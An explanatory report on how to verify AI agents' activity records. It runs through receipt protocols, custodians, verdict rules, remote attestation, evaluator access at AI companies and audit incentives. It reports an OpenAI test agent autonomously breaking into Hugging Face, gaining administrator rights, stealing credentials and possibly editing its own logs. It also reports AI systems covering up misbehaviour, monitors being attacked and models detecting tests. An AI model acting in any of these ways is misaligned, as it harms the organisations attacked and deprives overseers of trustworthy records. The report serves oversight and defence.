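An intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, shows how incomplete a real agent's logs can be. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described a break-in that an autonomous AI system carried out from start to finish. The company had used AI to analyse the more than 17,000 events in what it called the "full attacker action log", which took hours instead of days.

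*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from a later technical timeline, which was worded more carefully. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days "that we were able to recover". The agent had worked from another organisation's server, where it had gained administrator rights. Hugging Face retrieved only some of the agent's logs from that server, so the figure is a minimum. The agent could also have used its administrator rights to alter or delete its logs, though Hugging Face doesn't report that it did.

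Hugging Face matched the recovered actions with logs from its own platform. The logs gave it a second account of what happened on its systems, but not of what the agent did elsewhere.

The agent came from an internal test at OpenAI, which didn't immediately connect it with the break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have some stolen credentials revoked. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI needed Hugging Face's records to understand what its own agent had done.

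By 26 August there were four published accounts, from OpenAI, Hugging Face, the software company JFrog, and investigators from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. The site breached.company reports that the accounts agree on the forensic evidence and that they correct early stories, including its own, about a single agent acting over a weekend.

### Records that Calder didn't write

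The reviewer should look for similar outside accounts of Calder's payment. She has to make sure they come from outside, because a receipt can name the hospital as a source without the hospital's involvement. Farley's format has an optional field in which Calder's own software could state that the authorisation was "satisfied" and give the hospital's name and key identifier.

Farley lets a reviewer count such an entry as independent support only if it includes the hospital's own signature and she has checked that signature with a key from outside the receipt. She must also have grounds to believe that Calder doesn't control the key. The signed statement doesn't have to identify the receipt it appears in, so Calder could copy a genuine one from January into the March record. The reviewer therefore has to check the statement's date and subject as well.

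Published designs seldom describe independent checks. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed monitoring traces, but only 4 clearly showed that the party validating the agent's work was independent. The sample isn't representative, and companies may have controls they don't publish.

### Sello

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service an agent calls should sign the receipt. Figuera's protocol, Sello, would work like this if Calder's bank used it:

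1. Calder's agent sends the bank a payment instruction and an access token, a signed file that contains Calder's public encryption key.
2. The bank checks the token and makes the payment.
3. The bank writes a receipt with the type of action, a hash of the instruction, a hash of the result, the time, and whether the payment succeeded.
4. The bank encrypts the receipt with Calder's public encryption key and signs the encrypted version with the bank's own private key.
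5. The bank submits the signed receipt to a public transparency log.

Calder doesn't have the bank's private key, so it can't forge the receipt or change it later. The receipt contains only a hash of the instruction, so the reviewer also needs the instruction itself to confirm the amount.

Receipts require little extra computing. Figuera measured each receipt at 467 bytes, regardless of the action's size. On an Apple M2 laptop, the median time was about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to verify one. Checking 100,000 receipts would take about 32 seconds, and storing them would take about 47 MB. These times come from a simulated log on the same laptop, so they exclude the delay of sending receipts to a real log.

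Sello would be of limited help in Calder's dispute. Figuera designed it for an owner who doesn't trust the company hosting the agent. Calder both owns and operates the agent, so it holds the only key that can decrypt the receipts, and the reviewer would need Calder's cooperation to read them. Figuera suggests that a future version could encrypt each receipt so that a regulator could decrypt it too.

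The disputed approval is a harder problem. The buyer gave it on Calder's website, so the agent got the answer from Calder's own service, and Calder would have signed any Sello receipt for that call. If the hospital had run its own approval service, that service would have signed a receipt in March with a hash of "approved: €4,000". The hospital is also a party to the dispute and could have signed a false figure, but it would have had to do so before it had any reason to expect a dispute.

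Figuera acknowledges that an agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts, and that a service can collude with the operator. A log might also return only 10 of 20 matching receipts. All 10 would pass every test, and the owner wouldn't know about the others. To guard against this, the owner could download the whole log, have services submit to several logs, or use a log that signs a statement that its answer is complete. The largest obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

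### Custodians and activity counters

Emirdag's design requires less of the services, because the operator still writes and signs the records. The operator sends each record to an independent evidence custodian, which checks the signature, link and sequence number before accepting it. The custodian rejects any record whose stated capture time is more than 300 seconds before submission. After accepting a record, it signs a receipt with the record's position, chain value and time of admission.

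If a witness stores a hash twice a day, Calder has hours between hashes to rewrite its record. A custodian has a hash for every entry soon after Calder submits it. If Calder had submitted all five receipts, the custodian could show that the reviewer's copy was missing two.

But Calder decides what to submit. It also supplies the capture time, so it could hold a record back for a week and then submit it with a recent time. Emirdag argues that a gap in the sequence numbers is evidence of suppression, but a gap appears only if Calder's software numbered the record before Calder left it out. Emirdag also concedes that if an operator and a custodian collude, they can fabricate or suppress records, and anyone who relies on that custodian alone can't detect it.

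To find actions that the operator never recorded, Dogru compares receipts with a data source's own activity counters. Many databases count how often they have run each kind of request. A program called a reconciler takes the counts at the start and end of a period and checks whether any receipt names the data behind each increase. For Calder's purchasing database, an invented day might look like this:

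| Part of the database | Count at 09:00 | Count at 17:00 | Receipts that name it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase orders | 1,200 | 1,203 | 1 | Matched |
| Supplier bank details | 88 | 89 | 0 | Observed without receipt |
| Price list | 540 | 540 | 1 | Receipted without observation |
| Automatic housekeeping | 9,000 | 9,412 | 0 | Excluded |

The reviewer would want to know who opened the supplier's bank details. If the record has no entry for this, the agent may have bypassed the recording software, but a fault in that software could also leave the entry out, so Dogru forbids anyone to present a missing entry as proof of a breach.

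The table assumes that Calder has declared in advance that one agent action can cause up to four requests to the purchase orders, and that the comparison should ignore housekeeping. Such declarations are necessary because one action often causes several database requests, but they could also let Calder hide things. The three purchase-order requests might all belong to one order, or one of them might belong to a second order with no receipt. Dogru requires the result to identify Calder's declaration by its hash and to list every exclusion with its rule, so the reviewer can at least see what she is relying on.

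A fifth outcome, indeterminate, covers cases that the evidence can't settle. Dogru added a rule about clocks after the program that implements the draft wrongly warned of a possible bypass. A receipt had fallen three seconds outside a two-hour period because the database and the recording software used different clocks. The program now reports such cases as indeterminate unless the operator has declared a maximum clock difference and the gap exceeds it.

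Dogru's best overall result is "no-exceptions", meaning the comparison left nothing unresolved under the operator's declaration. If any counter is lower at the end of the period than at the start, the whole period is invalid, because somebody may have reset the counter. But Calder runs both the agent and the database, and an administrator could suppress the counters. The bank's count of Calder's payments would be much better evidence, because Calder can't change it.

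### Valid, invalid and unverifiable

Once the reviewer has gathered what she can, she has to state a result. Msebenzi allows a checker three verdicts. *Valid* means that it completed every check and all of them passed. *Invalid* means that it obtained a key and the record failed against it. *Unverifiable* means that it couldn't complete the check. In Calder's case:

| Situation | Verdict |
|---|---|
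| Every check passes with the key from the hospital's contract | Valid |
| The key fingerprint in the receipts doesn't match that key | Invalid |
| The checker has to get the key from Calder's website, which is down | Unverifiable |
| The approval gives two amounts under the same name | Unverifiable |
| E₃ is missing between E₂ and E₄ | Unverifiable |

Only a verdict of "valid" may count as success, and an empty file can't receive that verdict. Stone's script for AIVS, by contrast, returns a success code even when it has skipped a signature it can't verify.

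If an unfinished check counted as a pass, an operator could get an altered record approved by preventing the check from finishing. Calder, for example, could take its key page offline or put a number in the record that the checker can't read exactly. Msebenzi also forbids the checker from trying another source when the proper one fails, because the checker might then approve the record under a key that the record never named.

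An unfinished check isn't proof of cheating either. A company may have removed an old key from its website during routine maintenance, or signed receipts before publishing the key. Msebenzi tells operators to publish each key before using it and to keep old keys available for as long as anyone may need to check the records. The reviewer can ask Calder to fix the problem and then rerun the check.

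Msebenzi separates "invalid" from "unverifiable" so that a reader can tell a rewritten record from a key that the checker couldn't reach. But a deleted receipt gets the same verdict as a website that is down, even though the deleted receipt is far more suspicious.

The same alteration might also get either verdict. If a clerk changes the approval, its signature fails, which makes the record invalid. The link from the payment also fails, which makes the record unverifiable. The checker has to stop at the first failure, but Msebenzi's steps don't specify whether it should finish testing one receipt before starting on the next. Two careful programmers could therefore write checkers that return different verdicts on the same file. Msebenzi lets checkers give a more detailed reason next to the verdict, and the reviewer should insist on one.

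### A verification report

A one-word verdict leaves out most of what a reader needs. Farley puts such details in a separate report that identifies the receipt by its hash and carries the signature of whoever did the checking. Farley's draft doesn't define such a report. It should at least name:

- the record and its hash
- each checker and its hash, who wrote it, and how the reviewer obtained it
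- the public key and where it came from
- the source of any count or final hash used to test for missing receipts
- what the reviewer did not check

Suppose the reviewer in Calder's dispute ran the hospital association's checker and a second one that a programmer wrote from the specification. The hospital had a copy of Calder's public key in a contract signed in January. Calder had never used a witness or a custodian. Her report might read as follows, with the hashes shortened:

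| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | Three receipts from Calder; file hash 7d41…c09e |
| Verdict | Valid: all signatures and links pass in both checkers |
| First checker | Hospital association's script; hash 91ab…03f7; written by the association's programmers; downloaded from its website and compared with another hospital's copy |
| Second checker | Script written from the published specification by a programmer who had not seen the first; hash e260…5b18; received directly from the programmer |
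| Public key | Copied in full from the January contract; identical to the key in Calder's parcel |
| Missing receipts | None between the first and the last; no outside count or final hash, so later receipts may be missing |
| Other records | The supplier's bank statement shows that €40,000 arrived |
| Not checked | Whether the buyer approved €4,000 or €40,000; whether Calder rewrote and re-signed the record before sending it; whether Calder has given anyone else a different version; whether the agent took actions that Calder didn't record |

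Calder could truthfully say that two independent checkers had found its record valid, and the hospital could cite the same report to show that neither had tested the disputed figure. The reviewer could ask Calder for any messages its agent received after the payment, and ask the hospital for the buyer's emails from the same day. If the buyer did write to object, the hospital may still have the message that Calder deleted.

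## Running a checker on the operator's machines

In Calder's dispute, the reviewer worked with a copy of the record on her own laptop. Many operators wouldn't send her a copy, because the record may contain other customers' prices, which competitors would like to see, or personal details, such as a patient's name that somebody typed into an order.

Developers also have to protect their AI models from theft. A thorough test may require a model's weights, which are the numbers that training produced. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer, and a copy held by an evaluator could be stolen from there. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information.

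Some records are too large to move. If an operator's agents run 10 million sessions a day and each session produces 2 megabytes of text, the record grows by 20 terabytes a day. Sending one day's record over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 44 hours, so the copy would fall further behind every day.

A good record format removes part of the problem. Emirdag's format, for example, lets a reviewer check the order of the entries without reading them. But she can't decide what "starting with the trial batch" meant without reading the message. If the contents have to stay at Calder, her program has to run on a machine that Calder controls, where Calder's staff could give the program a different record or type the verdict themselves.

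### Information barriers in arms inspection

Governments have studied the same conflict in nuclear disarmament for decades. When a country has promised to dismantle its warheads, foreign inspectors may want to confirm that a sealed container holds one. Plutonium gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a detector next to the container could identify the plutonium. But the full measurement would also reveal a good deal about the warhead's design, which the host country wants to keep secret. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids countries with nuclear weapons from helping others acquire them.

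An information barrier is equipment that takes the measurement but hides it. The detector sends the measurement to a small computer in a closed box, which compares it with criteria both countries have agreed on. The only output is a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such barriers between 1996 and 2002.

The host must examine the box to make sure it leaks no secrets, which specialists call certification, and the inspectors must examine it to make sure the light is accurate, which they call authentication. A host that built the box might have hidden a switch in it that turns the light green, while inspectors who built it might have hidden a memory chip that stores the whole measurement for them to take home. Either side could also tamper with a properly built box while alone with it.

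If the checker runs on Calder's server, Calder needs to know that the program won't copy prices into its output, and the reviewer needs to know that the verdict came from the right program and the right record. Keeping the output short protects Calder only if the reviewer can't keep asking questions. By repeatedly asking whether a price was above some figure, she could find any whole-euro price up to €100,000 within 17 questions, because each answer can halve the range and 2¹⁷ is 131,072. The two sides should therefore agree on the full list of questions before the program runs.

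### What the exercises could test

Britain and Norway began developing an information barrier together in 2007. They wanted it to be robust, simple and fairly cheap, and because they worked jointly, neither country had to accept a device that the other had designed alone. In June 2009 they held an exercise in Norway on how to let foreign inspectors into a sensitive site. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the country with the warhead, and Britain played the inspectors. A radioactive cobalt source took the place of the plutonium.

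Swapping roles kept real British secrets out of the exercise, but it also limited what the exercise could show, because a box that identifies cobalt may still fail to identify weapons plutonium or protect a real design. In their report the following year, the two countries listed the role of countries without nuclear weapons among the subjects for further study. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a paper by the two countries for a conference of the treaty's members, still presented the work as research.

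Britain and the United States can test more realistically because a 1958 agreement lets them exchange classified information about nuclear weapons. The U.S. Department of Energy (2017) describes a joint programme that progressed from research exchanges to increasingly realistic dismantlement exercises. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that an exercise the two countries sponsored in 2010 and 2011 showed how easily participants' confidence in the process could be disrupted. Real adversaries would probably find the process harder than these close allies did in a rehearsal.

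Calder and the reviewer could have the same trouble. If Calder's server restarts halfway through a check, the reviewer may suspect that somebody swapped the record, even if the cause was a routine update. They could agree beforehand to repeat the whole check after any interruption, with both sides present.

### Choosing one unit in ten

Inspectors would like to take the box apart after using it, but the host won't let it leave because its memory may by then hold secrets. Instead, the host can supply ten identical boxes. The inspectors roll dice to pick one and use it immediately while both sides watch. They take the other nine home and dismantle them.

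If the host altered one unit, the inspectors have a 1 in 10 chance of using it. Otherwise they dismantle it and catch the host. If the host altered more than one, the inspectors always catch the host, because at least one altered unit is among the nine they dismantle.

This calculation assumes that dismantling an altered unit would reveal the alteration. Suppose instead that each examination of an altered unit succeeds with probability q. A host that alters k of the ten units gets away with it only if the inspectors use an altered unit and then overlook the alteration in the other k − 1:

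(k/10) × (1 − q)^(k − 1)

The host would choose whichever k gives the best chance:

| Chance that an examination reveals the alteration (q) | Host's best choice | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Alter 1 unit | 10% |
| 50% | Alter 1 or 2 units | 10% |
| 10% | Alter 9 or 10 units | 39% |
| 0% | Alter all 10 units | 100% |

Even the 39% is optimistic, because the formula treats the nine examinations as independent. Inspectors who don't know what to look for will overlook the same alteration nine times, so the host can safely alter every unit. Altered computer chips are especially easy to overlook.

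A reviewer doesn't need this method for program files, because she can compare hashes, but she might use it for machines. Calder could supply ten identical laptops, and she could pick one at random to check the record in Calder's office and take the other nine away to examine. Calder would keep the laptop she had used, because it had held its customers' prices. For a dispute over €40,000, it would be cheaper for the two sides to go to a shop together and buy one laptop.

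In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way for inspectors to use random choice without a secret measurement inside a box. The inspectors compare the warhead in the container with one they have good reason to think is genuine, such as one from a deployed missile. Suppose that, ignoring random noise, neutrons passing through a genuine warhead add 630 counts to a detector. The host secretly loads 370 counts into each detector beforehand, so the final reading is 1,000. The inspectors see that both readings are 1,000 but don't learn that the warhead added 630 counts.

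If a fake warhead adds only 500 counts, the host has to load 500 into the detector meant for it. But the inspectors decide at random which detector goes with which warhead. If they swap the detectors, the readings are 1,130 and 870, which exposes the fake. The host escapes detection half the time in one round and 1 time in 32 over five rounds.

A zero-knowledge proof can do something comparable for records. Calder could use one to prove that a named checker returns "valid" for a record with a given hash, without showing anyone the record. Producing the proof takes far more computing than running the checker, though that would hardly matter for three receipts.

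### Enclaves and remote attestation

An enclave, the protected part of a processor that attestable builds also rely on, can give the reviewer evidence about a program on a machine she has never touched. This is called remote attestation. Suppose the hospital association has published its checker's hash, and Calder has a server with an enclave:

1. The reviewer sends Calder a new random number.
2. Calder loads the checker into the enclave, and the processor computes a hash of the program as it loads.
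3. The checker creates a pair of keys. The private key never leaves the enclave.
4. The processor signs a report that contains the program's hash, the random number and a hash of the checker's public key. The chip maker has certified the key that signs the report.
5. The reviewer tests the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the program's hash with the one from the association. The random number shows that Calder hasn't sent an old report.
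6. Calder gives the record to the checker, which signs the verdict together with the record's final hash.

With N for the random number and K for the checker's public key, the reviewer receives

report = Sign_chip( H(program) ‖ N ‖ H(K) )
result = Sign_checker( H(E₃) ‖ verdict )

The reviewer uses the report to confirm that K belongs to the association's program, and then uses K to test the result. Calder's staff can no longer type "verified" themselves, because they don't have the checker's private key, but they still choose which record to give the checker. If a witness stored the final hash in March, the reviewer can compare that hash with the one in the result. Otherwise she learns only that a genuine checker accepted some file.

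She also has to trust several people:

| Who | What they could still do |
|---|---|
| The chip maker | Certify a false key or build a weakness into the chip |
| Whoever has the server in their building | Attack the hardware and extract a signing key |
| The checker's author | Leave out a necessary test |
| The operator | Supply a false record |

Physical attacks are a serious threat because the party under review may own the building where the checker runs. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix presented TEE.fail, an attack that records the traffic between a server's processor and its memory using a device they built for less than $1,000. They recovered a key that Intel's system uses to sign reports, and an attacker with such a key can sign a report for a program that never ran in an enclave. Intel and AMD, which also makes processors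 with enclaves, say their products aren't designed to withstand such physical attacks.

The reviewer should therefore prefer an enclave on a server that Calder rents from a large cloud company. Calder's staff can't open that server, and the cloud company has no stake in a hospital's order of infusion pumps.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses remote attestation on a large scale in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. An iPhone encrypts each request so that only servers running approved software can read it, and Apple lists the approved software in a public log. This is meant to keep users' data private from everyone else, including Apple. A reviewer could use the same method to confirm which checker an operator ran.

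Outsiders can examine much of Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC). In October 2024 Apple released a security guide, compiled programs, the source code of key components, and a Virtual Research Environment. Anyone whose Mac has an Apple chip can install and test the PCC software in this environment.

Apple, the operator, also wrote the environment, which runs on Apple's operating system and chips. Researchers who distrust Apple can study the published programs with other companies' analysis tools, as Contag and colleagues did with Volkswagen's engine software, but this takes much more work where Apple hasn't released the source code. They still have to trust Apple's hardware for evidence that the real servers run the same programs.

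Apple has published much more about the tools than about what people have found with them. Its security research page lists no posts between October 2024 and June 2026 about flaws that outsiders found in PCC. Apple's general reward programme pays up to $2 million for a discovery, so researchers have a good reason to look. The lack of published flaws is mildly reassuring, but outsiders can't tell from it how many people searched or what they reported privately.

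In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) lists three layers of hardware protection: NVIDIA's graphics processors, Intel's main processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that any component that could leak users' data needs supporting evidence from the hardware of at least two independent vendors. Apple also keeps a ledger of every Google machine in the system to make it harder for someone to slip in an altered server. Apple can add entries to the ledger but cannot change existing ones unnoticed.

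An attacker who stole Intel's signing key would therefore still need to defeat another vendor's hardware. This is safer than trusting one chip maker, provided the two products don't share a weakness. Apple also says it doesn't rely on enclaves alone to stop attacks by people with special access to the machines. It holds that outsiders should be able to inspect every layer of software, from the firmware up.

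For the Google version, Apple promises to publish all compiled programs and to supply research tools. Researchers in its reward programme will also be able to use live servers in a special research mode, though Apple still controls that access. Apple planned to introduce the protections gradually during a summer preview, so early tests may not apply to the finished system.

Google's account, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), describes its platform as meeting rigorous security requirements, and NVIDIA's account describes the role of its processors. Both companies helped build the system, so neither account is an independent test of it.

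### Evaluators inside AI companies

Remote attestation suits a reviewer who already has a program and a fixed question. Evaluators of the most advanced AI models often have to explore first, reading what a model did and trying new tests. In 2026 some did this with access to AI companies' internal systems.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk that AI agents inside these companies would act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. An evaluator who sees only the final answer may miss a plan that the model wrote only in its reasoning.

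In October Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants evaluators to see that material and publish their reasoned conclusions.

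METR set out its own approach to risk assessments on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. Its terms let it disclose whether a company has redacted anything and whether its findings depend significantly on the missing parts. Three of its 2026 publications show how much the arrangements can differ:

| Publication | What METR had to work with | What METR says about redactions |
|---|---|---|
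| Pilot with four companies, February to March | Internal models with raw chains of thought, among other things | Nothing else important to the conclusions is missing, except where the report notes it |
| Review of part of Anthropic's August risk report | Only Anthropic's internal version of that report | None, though Anthropic could have redacted any part or vetoed publication |
| Assessment of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, October | Extensive inside access | Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

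The middle row describes *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who call their review relatively lightweight. They made minor changes after Anthropic commented but didn't change any conclusions. Readers can see the whole review, but its quality is limited by the quality of the report Anthropic wrote.

The last row has the opposite problem. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Outsiders can't check whether METR chose the best interpretation, so they have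 to trust its judgment.

METR's independence matters more for that reason. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the companies they evaluate. METR accepts free model access and usage from several AI companies, which it needs for its work and which a company could withdraw. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably survive a quarrel with one company, although it would lose access to that company's models.

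Reviewers with inside access have already found problems that the companies had missed. A METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported similar results from OpenAI, where one of its employees worked for three weeks with someone from Redwood Research. These monitoring systems help to create the records that reviewers later rely on. METR also warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and that companies should therefore protect the tools that observe agents as carefully as other critical security systems.

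An evaluator who uses the company's equipment may also depend on the company's search tool to find transcripts, the full texts of what agents read, wrote and did. The choice of transcripts can determine whether the evaluator sees any misbehaviour. If 1% of a company's transcripts show serious misbehaviour, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of including none of them, while a sample of the same size selected by the company could leave them out every time.

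The evaluator can test the search tool by running some sessions herself and checking that they appear in the results. If the tool loses 10% of sessions at random, 20 test sessions have only about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of all appearing, so the test would detect accidental losses fairly reliably. But a company that wanted to hide something would know which sessions were hers and show her all of them. A better test would be to compare the tool's results with an outside count, such as one kept by a witness.

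Other evaluators also have to be able to repeat the work. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of the Anthropic arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. An outsider can repeat a test only with the same tools and a comparable model, so it matters who supplies the tools.

### Petri and Inspect

Petri is an open-source tool for testing how AI models behave. It came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which released it in October 2025 and has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Petri creates new situations and records what the model does in them, rather than examining records of past actions.

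A researcher writes a short description of a situation. An AI model called the auditor then acts it out with the model under test. As Anthropic explains, the auditor can send messages, invent tools, make up the results those tools return, and go back to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Another AI model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for behaviour such as deception.

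In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic said this would keep Petri independent of any AI company, so that people would regard its results as neutral. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had already made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

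The handover means Anthropic can't change the official version on its own, but a weakness in Anthropic's original design would remain until somebody found it. AISI is in a better position than a reviewer with a compiled checker from Calder, because it can read Petri's code and alter its own copy. It should also choose the auditor and judge carefully, because a Claude model that judges another Claude model may overlook the mistakes they share.

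A model may detect that Petri is testing it, just as a car's software may detect a laboratory emissions test. Anthropic acknowledges that models can often do this from artificial details. The new version of Petri has an add-on called Dish, which makes detection harder by running tests with the instructions and surrounding software that the model has in real use. For a commercial agent, those materials usually belong to the operator, so an outside evaluator would have to get them from the operator and then confirm that they were the real ones.

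AISI wrote Inspect for its own evaluations and released it as open-source software in 2024. Inspect runs tests that evaluators supply. It sends the model tasks, lets it use tools in an isolated environment, scores the answers and saves a log. An AI company that runs Inspect is therefore using a government evaluator's tool, the reverse of what happens when AISI runs Petri, which an AI company designed.

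Petri and Inspect are less independent than their origins suggest. Petri runs on top of Inspect, and Anthropic now lists Inspect among Meridian Labs' tools. If Inspect saved part of a transcript wrongly, Petri's judge would read the same error. An evaluator who wants to check an important result independently should repeat at least a few of the tests with software that uses neither tool.

Calder's reviewer could use Petri to study the disputed purchase. She could describe a buyer who writes "Go ahead with the pumps, starting with the trial batch", run that scenario 50 times with Calder's agent, and count how often it orders all the pumps. She would need Calder's real instructions for the agent and the model version it used in March. If Calder has replaced either since then, she would be testing a different agent.

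## Who appoints the reviewer and what the law gives them

A reviewer with her own checker and laptop can still write a false report. If Calder chooses her, pays her and decides whether to hire her again, she has a reason to be lenient that no software can remove. Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat worked under those conditions. They had the same measuring equipment as the people who later checked their work, but it did little to prevent false reports.

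### The pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories that were likely to pollute heavily to have an outside audit every year. An auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the factory and the state regulator. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to be recertified every two years. An audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for a false report.

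Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the required measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. Their two-year experiment covered all 473 factories that needed this kind of audit in two regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half at random, 233 factories, and changed the system for those:

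| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory hires one | The researchers assign one at random |
| Payment | The factory pays what it negotiates | A central fund pays a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat checks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges measure 20% of the readings again, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy, second year only | None | 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well the auditor's readings match the repeat checks |

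The colleges used the same methods as the auditors and typically visited about ten days after them. Near the end of the second year, they also visited a sample of factories under the old system, whose auditors didn't know that anyone might check. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reported readings with the colleges' readings under both systems.

For airborne particles, auditors under the old system reported 7% of factories above the legal limit, while the colleges' repeat checks found 59% above it. The auditors placed 73% of factories just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% in the repeat checks. An auditor can write down a reading just under the limit without measuring anything, and it attracts less attention than a suspiciously low one.

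Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that to about 5%, but some false reporting continued. For particles, auditors under the new system placed 39% of factories just under the limit, while the colleges found 14% in that range.

Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than the comparison group's. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and the smaller change in air pollution could have been due to chance. The share of readings within the limits hardly rose, because the reductions came mostly from the dirtiest factories, which the regulator punishes most severely. The size of the effect depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison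 group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11, though they had evidence that the extreme readings were genuine.

### Which of the changes mattered

The factories under the new system got random assignment, central payment and repeat checks at once, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. Duflo and colleagues considered their sample too small to test the changes separately.

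The reward for accuracy started a year later, which gives some evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at the factories under the new system had been falling, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other factories just as the reward began. The reward probably made auditors more honest, but the jump could also have come from something else that changed for those factories at the same time. The evidence on repeat checks is weaker. Under the old system, auditors reported more accurately after a surprise check at one of their factories, which suggests they had realised it could happen again.

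The data don't isolate the effect of random assignment or central payment. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor assigned by the regulator but paid too little to cover the work will still skip measurements. An auditor who faces repeat checks but depends on factories for business can still profit from a reputation for leniency.

The experiment rules out the explanation that the new system attracted better auditors. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the factories assigned to them than at the factories that had hired them.

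A hospital association could copy the arrangement for agents' records. It could keep a list of reviewers, assign them at random, and pay them a fixed fee from a fund that all operators contribute to. It could also have someone else repeat one review in five with a different checker. A reviewer who falsified ten reports would then have about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that none of those reviews would be repeated.

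But a repeat review would reveal less than it did in Gujarat, because the colleges took a new sample from the factory's chimney or waste pipe, while a second reviewer of Calder's record would get the same file from Calder. The second reviewer could discover that the first one never ran the checks, but not that Calder had signed a false figure. Duflo and colleagues also warn that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries.

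### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies its main record-keeping duties to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or identify people by their faces. Calder's purchasing agent probably isn't high-risk, but a hospital's recruitment agent would be. The Act distinguishes a system's provider, who develops it and offers it under their own name, from its deployer, who uses it.

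According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale, and supervise its operation. Systems that identify people at a distance must record specific details, such as when each use started and ended. Article 12 has no rule about hashes, signatures or outside custody, so an ordinary editable log could satisfy it.

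Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, and also requires them to cooperate with the authorities. Other laws can change the period. Six months is short for a dispute. If Calder's agent were high-risk and Calder kept its logs for only the minimum, it could delete the log of a March payment in September, and a hospital that noticed the overcharge in its year-end accounts would be too late.

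None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision. Systems already in use on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

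### What EU authorities can demand

Once the duties apply, a provider will have to give a national authority the logs under its control if the authority makes a reasoned request (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 21*). The authority will also have full access to the system's documentation and its training and testing data where it needs them for its work (European Commission, *Article 74*).

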